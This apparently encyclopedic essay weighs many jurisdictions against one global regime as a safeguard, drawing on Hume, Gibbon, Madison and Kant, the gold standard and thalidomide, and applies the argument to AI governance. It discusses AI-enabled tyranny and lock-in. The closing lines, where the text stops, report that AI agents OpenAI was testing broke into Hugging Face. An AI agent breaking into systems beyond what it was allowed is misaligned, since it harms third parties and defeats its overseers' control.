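# Many jurisdictions as a safeguard against the failure of a single global regime

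## What the argument says and where it comes from

Jurisdictional diversity is the existence of several jurisdictions that make different rules and can act without one another's permission. A jurisdiction here means a territory or body of people, such as France, California or the European Union, under one authority that can make and enforce its own rules. People who study war, pandemics or climate change often see the world's division into nearly two hundred states as an obstacle, because no single government has authority everywhere these problems spread. Other writers, from the eighteenth century to the present debate about artificial intelligence, have seen the same division as a safeguard, because the other governments remain if one makes a terrible mistake or becomes a tyranny.

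Their target is a global regime, meaning one set of binding rules, with one authority to enforce it, that covers the whole world on some matter or on all matters. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Any authority can fail. It can err honestly, it can collapse, or it can suffer capture, which means that a faction, firm or ruler takes control of it and uses it for private ends.
2. When an authority that covers the whole world fails, no outsider remains to resist it, correct it or do its job instead.
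3. Separate jurisdictions seldom all fail in the same way at the same time.
4. So a world of several jurisdictions runs a lower risk of a worldwide mistake that nobody can reverse.

Few people dispute the first premise, that authorities fail, but even a small yearly risk of failure becomes large over time. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, the legal scholar Ilya Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of falling to dictatorship each year. The chance that it falls at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. (Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it survives.) The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and a national democracy with the same yearly risk would also have a 63 per cent chance of falling. But other countries can help end a national dictatorship. Foreign armies destroyed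 Nazi Germany, and the example of freer neighbours helped to bring down the Soviet bloc. Somin points out that a world dictatorship would face neither threat. A world government would therefore be a single point of governance failure, meaning an authority whose error, capture or collapse harms everyone because no other authority can act in its place.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt because governments copy one another, buy the same technology and panic over the same events. The conclusion applies only to mistakes that are both worldwide and irreversible. Local failures would still be common, since ten independent governments, each with Somin's 1 per cent yearly risk, would together produce a new dictatorship about once a decade. This leads to the opposing worry that some dangers harm everyone if any one jurisdiction fails to prevent them,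 so that everyone's safety depends on the most reckless government.

### Five arrangements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind under one common political authority. Hardly anyone working on AI proposes that, but Somin extends the warning to strong global institutions of any kind, arguing that they may grow into a state in all but name. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between arrangements, so it is useful to distinguish five of them.

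- A world state: one government over everybody, on all matters. It may have provinces with powers of their own, but no territory lies outside it.
- One binding global regime for AI among otherwise sovereign states: a single authority makes and enforces the rules on AI, and states keep their own armies, courts and taxes.
- Common minimum rules with diversity above them: a short list of restrictions binds every jurisdiction, and each is free to differ on everything else.
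- A few large blocs: three or four powers or alliances each set the rules for their own members, and no authority stands over the blocs.
- Many jurisdictions with no binding common rules: each decides for itself, though governments may still bargain, imitate and make voluntary pledges.

Premise 2 applies fully to a world state but only partly to a regime confined to AI, because nearly two hundred governments with soldiers and tax revenue could in principle withdraw from such a regime. They would lose that option if control of AI turned out to bring control of everything else.

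### The idea before AI

The case for a single authority is older than the case for many. In the early fourteenth century, Dante argued that two equal rulers in dispute need a third above them to judge, and that peace therefore requires one monarch over all. He also thought such a monarch would be harmless, since a man who already possesses everything has nothing left to covet, but later writers doubted this.

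David Hume, in *The Rise of Arts and Sciences* (1742), held that learning does best among neighbouring, independent states that trade, because limited territories restrain both power and authority. In a large state, he argued, the ruler's violence falls first on some distant part, where the majority does not notice it, and each discontented province is afraid to rebel without knowing what the others intend, whereas in a small state everybody hears of an outrage at once. Hume used "authority" to mean intellectual reputation. He thought a fashionable error has trouble crossing a border because jealous neighbours look for its faults. The French, for example, had taken up Descartes's philosophy with enthusiasm, but other nations found its weaknesses. He contrasted this with the medieval Church, under which a single school of philosophy displaced all the rest, and with China, where he supposed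 that no one had dared to contradict Confucius.

Hume's argument supports less than his admirers need it to. He admitted that Greece, his best case, also had the advantages of a good climate and a common language. Half of his mechanism depends on states being small, so a world of three or four giant blocs would lack that protection even though it had several governments. He also conceded in a footnote that the Chinese had lived in prosperity and good order under one monarch. He argued that China, with almost no neighbours to fear, had let its army decay, and that an emperor without a strong army had to govern by law or face revolt. If he was right, rivalry between states can make tyranny easier by giving every ruler a reason to keep soldiers who could also put down his subjects.

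Edward Gibbon was concerned with escape from tyranny rather than with learning, which had been Hume's concern. In *The Constitution in the Age of the Antonines*, part of the first volume of his history of Rome (1776), he wrote that the victim of a modern European tyrant could cross a frontier and find safety, a livelihood and the freedom to complain, while the tyrant had to reckon with his allies' advice and his enemies' attention. Rome filled the known world, and for an emperor's enemies it became a "safe and dreary prison". A fugitive who crossed its frontier would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes, or dependent kings who would gladly hand him back. Yet in the same chapter Gibbon named the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus, AD 96 to 180, as the happiest in human history, even though the whole empire was then under absolute rule. He was troubled that this happiness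 depended on the character of one man, and that neither senate nor law could correct a bad one.

Gibbon returned to the point in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781). He noted that Europe now had twelve kingdoms, three substantial republics and many smaller states, so an able ruler in one place might make up for a foolish one in another. A conqueror from the steppe would have to beat the Russians, Germans, French and British in turn, and if he succeeded, ten thousand ships would carry what remained of civil society to America. This is an early appeal to redundancy, the engineering practice of keeping more units than a job needs so that some can fail. Gibbon had also called Europe's wars temperate and indecisive, but his argument was soon tested. The French revolutionary wars began eleven years later, and Napoleon came to dominate most of the continent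 before a coalition defeated him, much as Gibbon had hoped one would. The American refuge existed only because Europeans had conquered it, and rivalry among their states did little to help the people already living there.

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* (1788) for Americans who were deciding whether to adopt a federal constitution. The constitution would divide the people's power first between the states and the federal government, and then among separate branches within each. Madison called this a "double security" because the governments would control each other while each also controlled itself. People who quote the phrase tend to leave out the second half of the essay, which argues against splitting the union. Madison wrote that citizens need protection from one another as well as from rulers, and that one faction easily becomes a majority in a small state. A large union has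 so many interests and sects that an unjust majority seldom forms. He argued that oppression would become easier in exact proportion as the union was split into smaller confederacies. He expected that Rhode Island, if left to itself, would soon call for an outside power to protect it from its own factions.

Madison wanted power divided within a union but disliked splitting the union into separate ones. Taken further, his reasoning about size would favour a union of the whole world, and he avoided that conclusion only by requiring that the society lie within a "practicable sphere", whose limits he did not state. He also did not show that the division of power between central and local government would last. Somin observes that in the United States, Canada and Australia the central government has tended to gain power, especially in emergencies.

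Immanuel Kant accepted that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them, but in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795) he still preferred them to a merger under one superior power. He wrote that laws lose vigour as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that first stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. Kant offered no evidence that law weakens with distance, and the claim may reflect how slow travel was in his time. His prediction of anarchy also conflicts with the modern argument, whose proponents fear that a world tyranny would last. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, Kant still regarded a world republic of free and equal citizens as the ideal end of history, and directed his objection at a universal monarchy.

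John Stuart Mill is often cited on this subject, but his argument bears on it less directly than that suggests. In *On Liberty* (1859) he credited Europe's progress entirely to its "plurality of paths", by which he meant differences among individuals, classes and cultures as much as among nations. He wrote that each group would gladly have forced the others onto its own path, but such attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time each group adopted what was good in the others. Mill thought Europe was already losing this variety as people came to read the same things, go to the same places and defer to the same public opinion, even though its states remained as separate as ever. This is a serious difficulty for the third premise, because states can stay separate while their people become more alike. Mill supported his main claim with a single comparison, to a China he believed had stood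 still for thousands of years, a picture few historians would now accept.

Research on American cities later supplied the measurements that these writers lacked. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) disputed the ideal of a single dominant government for each metropolitan area, nicknamed "Gargantua". They proposed seeing the existing tangle of local governments as a polycentric political system. A decade later, Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* restated the definition of such a system as one with many centres of decision making that are formally independent of each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom applied the idea in studying communities that manage natural resources in common, work for which she shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

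McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, defines polycentric governance more fully by its structure, process and outcome. Several authorities have overlapping responsibilities, and they adjust to one another and make agreements as they go. This produces a regular social order that handles both large and small tasks at a suitable scale and leaves groups able to govern themselves. There is supporting evidence, but it is local. In selected American metropolitan areas, residents under more polycentric arrangements were more satisfied with their physical security and with relations between the police and the community. Elinor Ostrom concluded that communities could sustain their management of a shared resource only within a wider polycentric system, which gave them several ways to make decisions and settle conflicts. McGinnis also acknowledges drawbacks. Organising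 takes considerable resources, citizens cannot easily tell whom to blame, and real polycentric systems have problems including entrenched inequalities and failures of coordination.

*Polycentricity*, by Aligica and Tarko, describes decision centres that have limited, autonomous powers and operate under an overarching set of rules. Under that definition, this research does not support a world without any global rules. A suburb whose police force goes wrong has courts, a state government and a constitution above it. Sovereign states have nothing comparable, so the closest match among the five arrangements is common minimum rules with diversity beyond them. Even for that arrangement, nobody has shown that findings about police departments apply to great powers.

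### Why AI reopened the question

After each of the world wars, people looked to a world authority mainly to prevent another war. AI is a different reason to want one. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that AI develops quickly and crosses borders easily, and that companies may leave a strictly regulated country for a more permissive one. The citizens of the stricter country remain exposed to whatever those companies then build. Another reason to want a world authority is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless governance becomes far stronger than it is. Chesterman thinks the most important thing missing is a set of red lines, above all against AI that nobody could control or contain.

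Little international governance of AI exists. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, and that about a hundred states were party to none. The initiatives are also overwhelmingly non-binding, so the current situation is closest to many jurisdictions with no binding common rules. The number of governments overstates the diversity of decision-makers, however, because a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about the most advanced systems, including what to build, how fast and with what safeguards.

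The same technology gives a global authority new ways to make itself permanent. This outcome is called lock-in, which means that nobody can change something, such as a ruling group or a set of values, for a very long time. Somin, following the economist Bryan Caplan, lists several technologies that could help a world dictatorship last: surveillance good enough to forestall coups and rebellions, medicine that prolongs the rulers' lives, and tests that screen their successors for loyalty. AI could also replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need, which is what the phrase "AI-enabled tyranny" refers to. The Roman emperors in Gibbon's history had no rival state able to remove them, but they were never safe, because they depended on armed men. Augustus feared his own legions, officers of the guard conspired to kill Caligula, and members of Domitian's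 household killed him. The ruler of a world state who could rely on AI instead would have no rival states to fear and much less to fear from people inside the regime.

Nobody can say with confidence how likely this is. Somin guesses that, even if a world government were formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent. The argument rests on how bad and how lasting the outcome would be. The reason for wanting a global authority is also closely connected to the reason for fearing one. To find and stop a forbidden AI project anywhere on earth, an authority would need inspectors, surveillance and some control over computing in every country, and whoever captured the authority would control all of these.

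## Single point of governance failure: how one worldwide regime can go wrong

A worldwide regime can do great harm without becoming a tyranny. Its officials may make an honest mistake that applies everywhere, or an industry may capture it. Its rules may grow so complicated over generations that it slowly decays, or its members may fail to agree on new rules in time to deal with a new danger. National governments fail in these ways too, but people in other countries still live under different rules. Deliberate tyranny, which is Caplan's main fear, has different causes and remedies.

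### A sincere mistake applied everywhere

A single global regime would not obviously make more mistakes than national governments do. It might make fewer, since it could hire the best experts from every country. But when it adopts a bad rule, every country follows it, so people cannot compare countries to see that the rule is causing the trouble, and no government can spare its own citizens by dropping it.

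The gold standard between the world wars came close to being a single worldwide regime that failed. A central bank on gold promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of the metal, which also fixed its exchange rate against every other gold currency. If it cut interest rates or created money to fight a slump, investors could move their funds abroad and drain its gold. So when the Depression began in 1929, governments could do little about falling prices and output while they kept the promise, and many regarded that promise as the basis of a sound economy.

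Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten countries of Western Europe. For each they took the gold value of the currency in 1935 and industrial production in the same year, both as a percentage of the 1929 level. The line that best fits the ten countries is

production = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency.

For a country that had kept its currency at full gold value, the regression line puts production about 15 per cent below its 1929 level. For Britain, where the pound had fallen to 59 per cent of its old gold value, it puts production about 13 per cent above. The slope is statistically significant (t = 3.51), and exchange rates account for a little over half of the variation between countries (adjusted R² = 0.56). Britain and the Scandinavian countries, which left gold early, grew much faster than France, the Netherlands and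 Belgium, which still produced less in 1935 than in 1929.

Ten countries are a small sample, and recovery might have led to devaluation rather than resulted from it. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that in every case the devaluation came first, and that the fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can hardly have forced them off the gold standard. They also trace each country's choice to its experience in the 1920s. The French had lived through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926 and would not consider devaluing before 1936, whereas the British left gold during the financial crisis of 1931 and hardly discussed going back. This is their best argument, because recovery in the 1930s cannot have caused events in the 1920s, although memories of those events may also have influenced other policies. Belgium and Germany fit the line badly. Belgium devalued only in 1935, and Germany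 used capital controls that had much the same effect as devaluation.

Some economists had argued that devaluation made little difference in certain countries. Later research has mostly supported the link between devaluation and recovery but changed the explanation. Eichengreen and Sachs stressed lower real wages, higher exports and cheaper credit, while Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke stress expectations in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (2024). Using more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations, they found that where a country left gold on a clear date, people began to expect rising prices, which lowers the real cost of borrowing. In an earlier version, *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions* (2020), they also estimated what would have happened if Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand had stayed on gold, and concluded that leaving probably caused the change in expectations. They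 acknowledge that many departures are hard to date, and they cite work that found no such change behind Germany's recovery.

This history helps the case for many jurisdictions, since governments could abandon a harmful rule without asking anyone's permission. But Eichengreen and Sachs found that the countries that devalued drew in gold, which hurt those that had not. Leaving one at a time also made investors nervous, so they hoarded gold. In Eichengreen and Sachs's model, every country would have gained if all had devalued together and expanded their money supplies, so a common authority willing to admit the mistake could have done better than separate exits. Moreover, independent governments had adopted the gold standard themselves, as their successors did with the Basel banking rules, so a mistake can spread across most of the world without a global regime.

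The Montreal Protocol, a treaty with a good reputation, is a smaller example. Governments agreed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and under it they encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. They did not agree to phase these down until the Kigali Amendment, nearly thirty years later. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the case to argue for more centralisation, because nobody had authority over both the ozone and the climate treaties. That is a fair reading, but the case also shows how a nearly universal treaty can spread a side effect to nearly every country.

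### Capture

Cihon and his co-authors studied the history of trade, environmental and security agreements for lessons about AI. They found two clear benefits of centralisation: efficiency and political power. A single body avoids duplicated work and spares poor states and campaign groups the cost of attending meetings all over the world. It can also have great influence. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, has made equal treatment of its members a basic rule of international trade, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

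A single global regulator is also an attractive target for capture, because a company that wants weaker rules everywhere has to persuade one set of officials instead of dozens. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. They add that a scattered system has a similar weakness, since only the richest governments and companies can afford to send people to every meeting. Having many institutions therefore protects better against ordinary lobbies than against very rich ones. This limits the safeguard's value for AI, where the companies with the most at stake are among the richest in the world.

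In the Cato Institute essay, Somin argues that voters are likely to be poor guards against capture. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people sensibly spend little time studying what their government does. He expects this "rational ignorance" to be worse under a world government, whose voters would have to judge policies for continents they know little about. A lobbyist has good reason to master the details that voters ignore. Under a regime confined to AI, however, voters would not be the main guards, because nearly two hundred member governments would also be watching. Their effectiveness would depend largely on whether their ministries kept enough expertise to notice when the central body was favouring someone.

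### Slow decay

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government would "rot". In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that biospheres and industries with many competing firms accumulate innovations over time, while individual organisms and firms, large software systems, legal codes and empires tend to stiffen and decay.

Programmers add features to software as the need arises, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work because it may break something elsewhere, so programmers make fewer changes, and eventually the owners replace the system. Hanson thinks law becomes tangled in the same way. A thorough revision can help for a time, as when the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised. Hanson leaves open whether global governance would decay like this, and whether keeping it simple and modular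 would be enough to prevent it.

In these examples, the systems that renew themselves are mostly populations, and the ones that decay are mostly members of populations. A biosphere outlasts its organisms because new ones replace them. The comparison is troubling because a world government would have nothing to replace it. But it would contain populations of its own, such as provinces, companies, parties and universities, whose members could still compete and replace one another. We cannot tell from an analogy whether that would be enough. Some of the comparisons are also weak. Bodies age for biological reasons that have no counterpart in government, and the research Hanson cites on firms found that older ones grow more slowly but are no more likely to die.

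Competition can also change a society in ways its members dislike. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory and their way of life spread. Assadi lists world government as one of three things that could stop competition from leading humanity into a future almost nobody would have chosen.

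Historical data provide a more direct test. Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues studied premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to see how the risk of death changes with age. *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), in the university's magazine Resource, reports that they studied 324 states from four millennia up to 1800. They left out recent states partly because these still exist and partly because modern states behave differently. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they also used a second database of 291 polities. In both databases, the risk that a state would end rose for roughly its first two centuries and then stayed high. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including growing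 inequality and environmental damage, but have not established which matter.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how a team compiled these records from expert opinion. The dataset counts a state as ended if it collapsed completely, but also if it had a coup, a new dynasty, or a change of constitution such as Rome's from republic to empire. The results may therefore reflect how long ruling houses last as much as how long societies do.

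A different dataset shows no sign of empires becoming more fragile with age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. Their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, the pattern expected if an empire's chance of ending is the same every year. A statistical test found no significant departure from that pattern (p = 0.71), but the test is lenient because Ciliberti took the average from the same data. The sample also treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. An earlier study of about forty empires also found no effect of age. It therefore remains uncertain whether states become more fragile as they grow older.

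Unlike all these states, a world government would have no neighbours. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* offers the nearest thing to evidence about that situation, using a computer model of agrarian states. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing rivals annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but they all collapsed from within and did not last correspondingly longer. This outcome partly follows from the model's assumption that every agrarian state builds up internal pressure as its elite runs out of positions.

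### Paralysis

A regime can start with good rules and honest officials and still fail because its members cannot change the rules in time. Suppose a change needs every member's consent, and each member independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing. With 19 members, the probability that the change passes is 0.99^19, or about 83 per cent. With 125 members, it falls to 28 per cent. Real negotiators can win over reluctant members with concessions, but that takes time.

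World trade talks slowed as more countries joined. In 1947, as Cihon and colleagues recount, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent among 125 parties. It also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

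Members can move faster if they admit fewer countries or demand less of each. Cihon, Maas and Kemp see this choice between breadth and depth in all multilateral agreements, and they think it is hardest for a central body that is meant to be powerful. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, but the United States later withdrew. In security matters, the states with the most advanced weapons have resisted strict rules. When talks on autonomous weapons dragged on in one United Nations forum, campaigners threatened to start again in another, as they had done to get a ban on landmines. They could make that threat only because no single body controlled the subject.

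A few states have far more at stake in AI than the rest, and private companies know more about it than governments do. Both features have slowed agreement on earlier technologies. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 the following year. An ineffective body may also do harm by continuing to exist, because governments can point to it as a reason not to create a better one. However, the authors selected the historical cases as illustrations, so they cannot be used to estimate how often central bodies become paralysed. Scattered arrangements can also be slow, as when the many separate trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO.

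### How yearly risks add up

Somin's point that small yearly risks mount up applies to these four failures as well as to dictatorship. If the chance of failure is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

With Somin's yearly risk of 1 per cent, the cumulative chance of failure passes one half after 69 years and reaches 63 per cent after a century. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century would be under 10 per cent, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that nobody knows.

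The three federations Somin discusses offer a rough check. By 2026 the United States, Canada and Australia had together accumulated about 520 years under their present constitutions without a dictatorship. If each had run a 1 per cent risk of dictatorship every year, the chance of that record would be about half of one per cent. The sample is biased because people study federations that survived, but the record suggests that a well-established democracy can have an annual risk well below 1 per cent. Somin would answer that a world government could face a higher risk, because most of its citizens would have little or no experience of democracy. In his view, the average country is closer to Germany in 1933 than to the modern United States.

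Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk. Suppose a world government is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure each year, or fragile, with a 1.9 per cent risk. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of failure within a century is about 47 per cent instead of 63. Each year the government survives is also some evidence that it is sturdy.

The assumption that the risk stays constant is the hardest to defend. It fits Ciliberti's empires but not Scheffer's states. The empires lasted 298 years on average, which implies a yearly risk of about a third of one per cent, or 29 per cent over a century. If the yearly risk instead rose steadily from zero to 1 per cent over two hundred years, a new regime would have a 22 per cent chance of failing in its first century and, if it survived, a 53 per cent chance in its second. Founders who judged it by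 its early decades would be too optimistic. The risk could also start high and then fall. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in modern Africa, found that the failure rate in many countries is U-shaped, starting high, falling in a middle period and rising again later.

These historical figures measure the chance that a state or empire ends, whereas Somin is concerned with a democracy becoming a dictatorship. The distinction matters because, if large states tend to break down with age, a world tyranny might too, unless new technology allowed its rulers to prevent it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says that a world government built on existing forms would probably not last long, and that he now worries more about a highly competent one with the wrong goals.

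### Safeguards inside a single regime

The founders of a single regime could try to build in ways to correct its mistakes. Courts could overturn decisions that favour a lobby, and voters could dismiss officials whose policies had failed. Provinces or other federal units could keep some powers and try different policies. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a set date unless members renew it, would make members reconsider old rules. Cihon and colleagues also suggest regular renegotiation and a modular structure that members can extend piece by piece. They attribute brittleness to bad design and think a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but they warn that locking in a poor one might be worse than having none.

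A sunset clause prevents deadlock from keeping a bad rule in force. But it is risky when the rule restrains something dangerous, because the restriction expires if members cannot agree to renew it.

Somin's objection to the whole proposal is that such limits wear away. He writes in the Cato Institute essay that constitutional safeguards "routinely buckle and break" in crises that seem to call for central control. In quieter times, he argues, politicians defend the rights of states or provinces only when that suits their party. He concedes that federalism has often kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been. His evidence from the United States, Canada and Australia also concerns power moving gradually to the centre, which is different from failure, since voters in all three countries still remove governments from office.

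His point about crises is more serious for AI. Governments may well create or strengthen a worldwide AI authority just after an accident or an attack, when few people would insist on courts, expiry dates or provincial rights. The founders could add a right to withdraw, which is in effect how countries escaped the gold standard. But the government most determined to build what the agreement forbids could withdraw too.

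## Redundancy: several governments as backups for one another

A country gains little from the right to withdraw from a global regime if it can no longer do the regime's job itself. Britain could leave the gold standard in 1931 because it still had a central bank, a currency and officials who knew how to run both. Engineers call this kind of spare capacity redundancy.

Much government duplication is redundant in the everyday sense of superfluous. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* cites an official count of 82 American federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. He traces them to congressional committees, which gain influence from having their own programmes, and nobody planned them as backups. A duplicate is worth its cost only if it could take over when the original fails and that failure would do serious harm.

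The number of governments is also a poor measure of redundancy. Only a handful have the staff, money and legal powers to examine an advanced AI system or restrain the company that built it, so only those few can back one another up.

Redundancy also differs from diversity. Two identical units protect against a random breakdown, such as a loose wire, which will seldom occur in both at once. But if the design contains a mistake, both units have it. The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. As Downer recounts in *When Failure is an Option* (2009), its guidance software produced a number too big for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup was running the same software and shut down a few milliseconds later. To guard against shared errors, engineers have separate teams build units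 that do the same job in different ways. Experiments suggest that such diverse units are safer than identical copies, though less safe than fully independent ones would be. Similarly, two governments that have copied the same faulty law could back each other up against an earthquake or a coup, but not against the fault in the law.

### From machines to governments

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Computers then depended on thousands of vacuum tubes, which often failed. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave.

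The political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot could use other parts of the aircraft to compensate for a faulty rudder. Administrative reformers wanted to give each task to exactly one agency. Landau objected that every agency would then have to be perfect, because nothing would make up for its failures. He also took from von Neumann the result that reliability grows geometrically as backups grow arithmetically, so a few backups may add a great deal of safety.

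Duplication can also reveal errors that a single unit would never notice. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, an Acquisition Talk blog post on Landau's paper, gives the example of rocket launches. The US Department of Defense was paying more than $400 million per launch on average, and did not learn that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million until a second company, SpaceX, built its own rocket.

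Landau extended the argument to federalism in *Federalism, Redundancy and System Reliability* (1973). Americans live under state and national governments with overlapping powers, and Landau regarded the overlap as a strength because one government could make up for the other's failures. This is close to Madison's "double security", put in engineering terms. Like the research on American cities, though, his argument concerns governments under a shared constitution.

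### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose that each of n jurisdictions has a probability p of failing over some period, that their failures are independent, and that one sound jurisdiction is enough. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that all of them fail is

p × p × … × p = p^n.

If each of five governments independently has a 0.2 probability of failing, the probability that all five fail is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about one in three thousand, compared with one in five for a single regime. Adding a sixth government would cut the risk of total failure to a fifth of its five-government value. The 0.2 figure is only an illustration, and most of the gain disappears if one cause can disable several governments at once.

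Some jobs need more than one survivor. If k sound jurisdictions are necessary, the chance of having too few is

Σ C(n, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to j = k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j jurisdictions out of n. For five jurisdictions with p = 0.2, it gives these results:

| Sound jurisdictions needed | Chance of having too few |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
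| 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 67% |

Five jurisdictions are therefore safer than a single regime with a 20 per cent risk of failure if the job needs no more than three of them to keep working. They are more dangerous than the single regime if the job needs four, and much more dangerous if any one failure harms everybody.

These figures leave out the damage that a failing unit can do to the others. An extra jet engine adds a backup, but it might also explode. Downer notes that this is why Boeing considered its 777 safer with two engines.

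They also leave out the work of noticing a failure and bringing in the backup. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, make detecting errors the first step in building a reliable system. On an aircraft, sensors and pilots do this, and they can get it wrong. In 1989, after one engine failed on a British Midland airliner, the crew shut down the working one, and the plane crashed. Engineers cannot solve this by duplicating the detector, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates.

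In world politics, nobody has the authority to declare that one government has failed and appoint another in its place. A global body with that authority would be a single point of failure. Without one, governments have to judge each other's failures themselves, and they may disagree or decide that intervening is too expensive.

### How many survivors are enough

Whether one sound jurisdiction is enough depends on what the others need from it. One small country with good libraries and universities might be able to preserve written knowledge. Practical knowledge is harder to preserve. The most advanced computer chips, for example, come from specialised suppliers in many countries, and one small surviving country could not keep that industry going.

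Even a small country can provide evidence that a rule is wrong, but only if it has done without the rule and people elsewhere can find out what happened. One such country is weak evidence, because it may have prospered for some other reason. Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten countries in their study of the gold standard, and two fitted the pattern badly. The number of countries needed to show that a rule is wrong, k, may therefore be well above one.

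The total room available for sheltering people matters more than the number of countries. One per cent of the world's population is more than 80 million people, and no country of five million could take them in, however well governed it was.

Restoring good government elsewhere requires power. Sweden and Switzerland remained democracies throughout the Second World War but could not free their neighbours. Defeating Nazi Germany took the combined strength of the United States, the British Empire and the Soviet Union, which was itself a dictatorship.

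Counting jurisdictions can therefore be misleading. Suppose that the sound ones can rescue the rest only if they hold more than half of the world's power. If five jurisdictions are equally strong, three must survive, and the risk of having too few is 5.8 per cent, as given in the table. If one of the five holds more than half of the power, the risk returns to 20 per cent, because the other four cannot make up for its failure however well they govern themselves. The unequal case is more realistic for AI, since the leading developers and most of the computing power are in the United States and China.

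### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in more than forty countries. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, thought the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She was particularly concerned by reports from Britain that the drug damaged nerves.

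Kelsey had still not approved thalidomide in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth. The FDA counted 17 cases in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken trial samples that Richardson-Merrell had given to doctors. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had several thousand cases.

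A single global regulator that approved thalidomide would have exposed Americans to the harm too, while one with Kelsey's judgement would have protected the Germans. Suppose each regulator has a 20 per cent chance of approving a drug like this. A single global regulator would then have a 20 per cent chance of exposing everyone and an 80 per cent chance of exposing no one. With many independent regulators, about a fifth of the world would usually be exposed. The average number of victims is the same either way, but having several regulators makes it less likely that everyone suffers at once. That is a great benefit if the harm could destroy a civilisation, and a smaller one if each injury is equally bad wherever it happens.

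One working engine can save everyone on board an airliner, but each government looks after its own citizens. Having several regulators limited the thalidomide disaster without preventing it, since Kelsey could keep the drug out of American pharmacies but had no power over German ones. Nor could anyone tell from the regulators' disagreement which of them was right. The proof came from countries where women had taken the drug, and Kelsey's original worry had been about nerves rather than birth defects.

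### California sues OpenAI

A federation is more like the airliner, because its state and national governments are responsible for many of the same people. A current test involves the AI company OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

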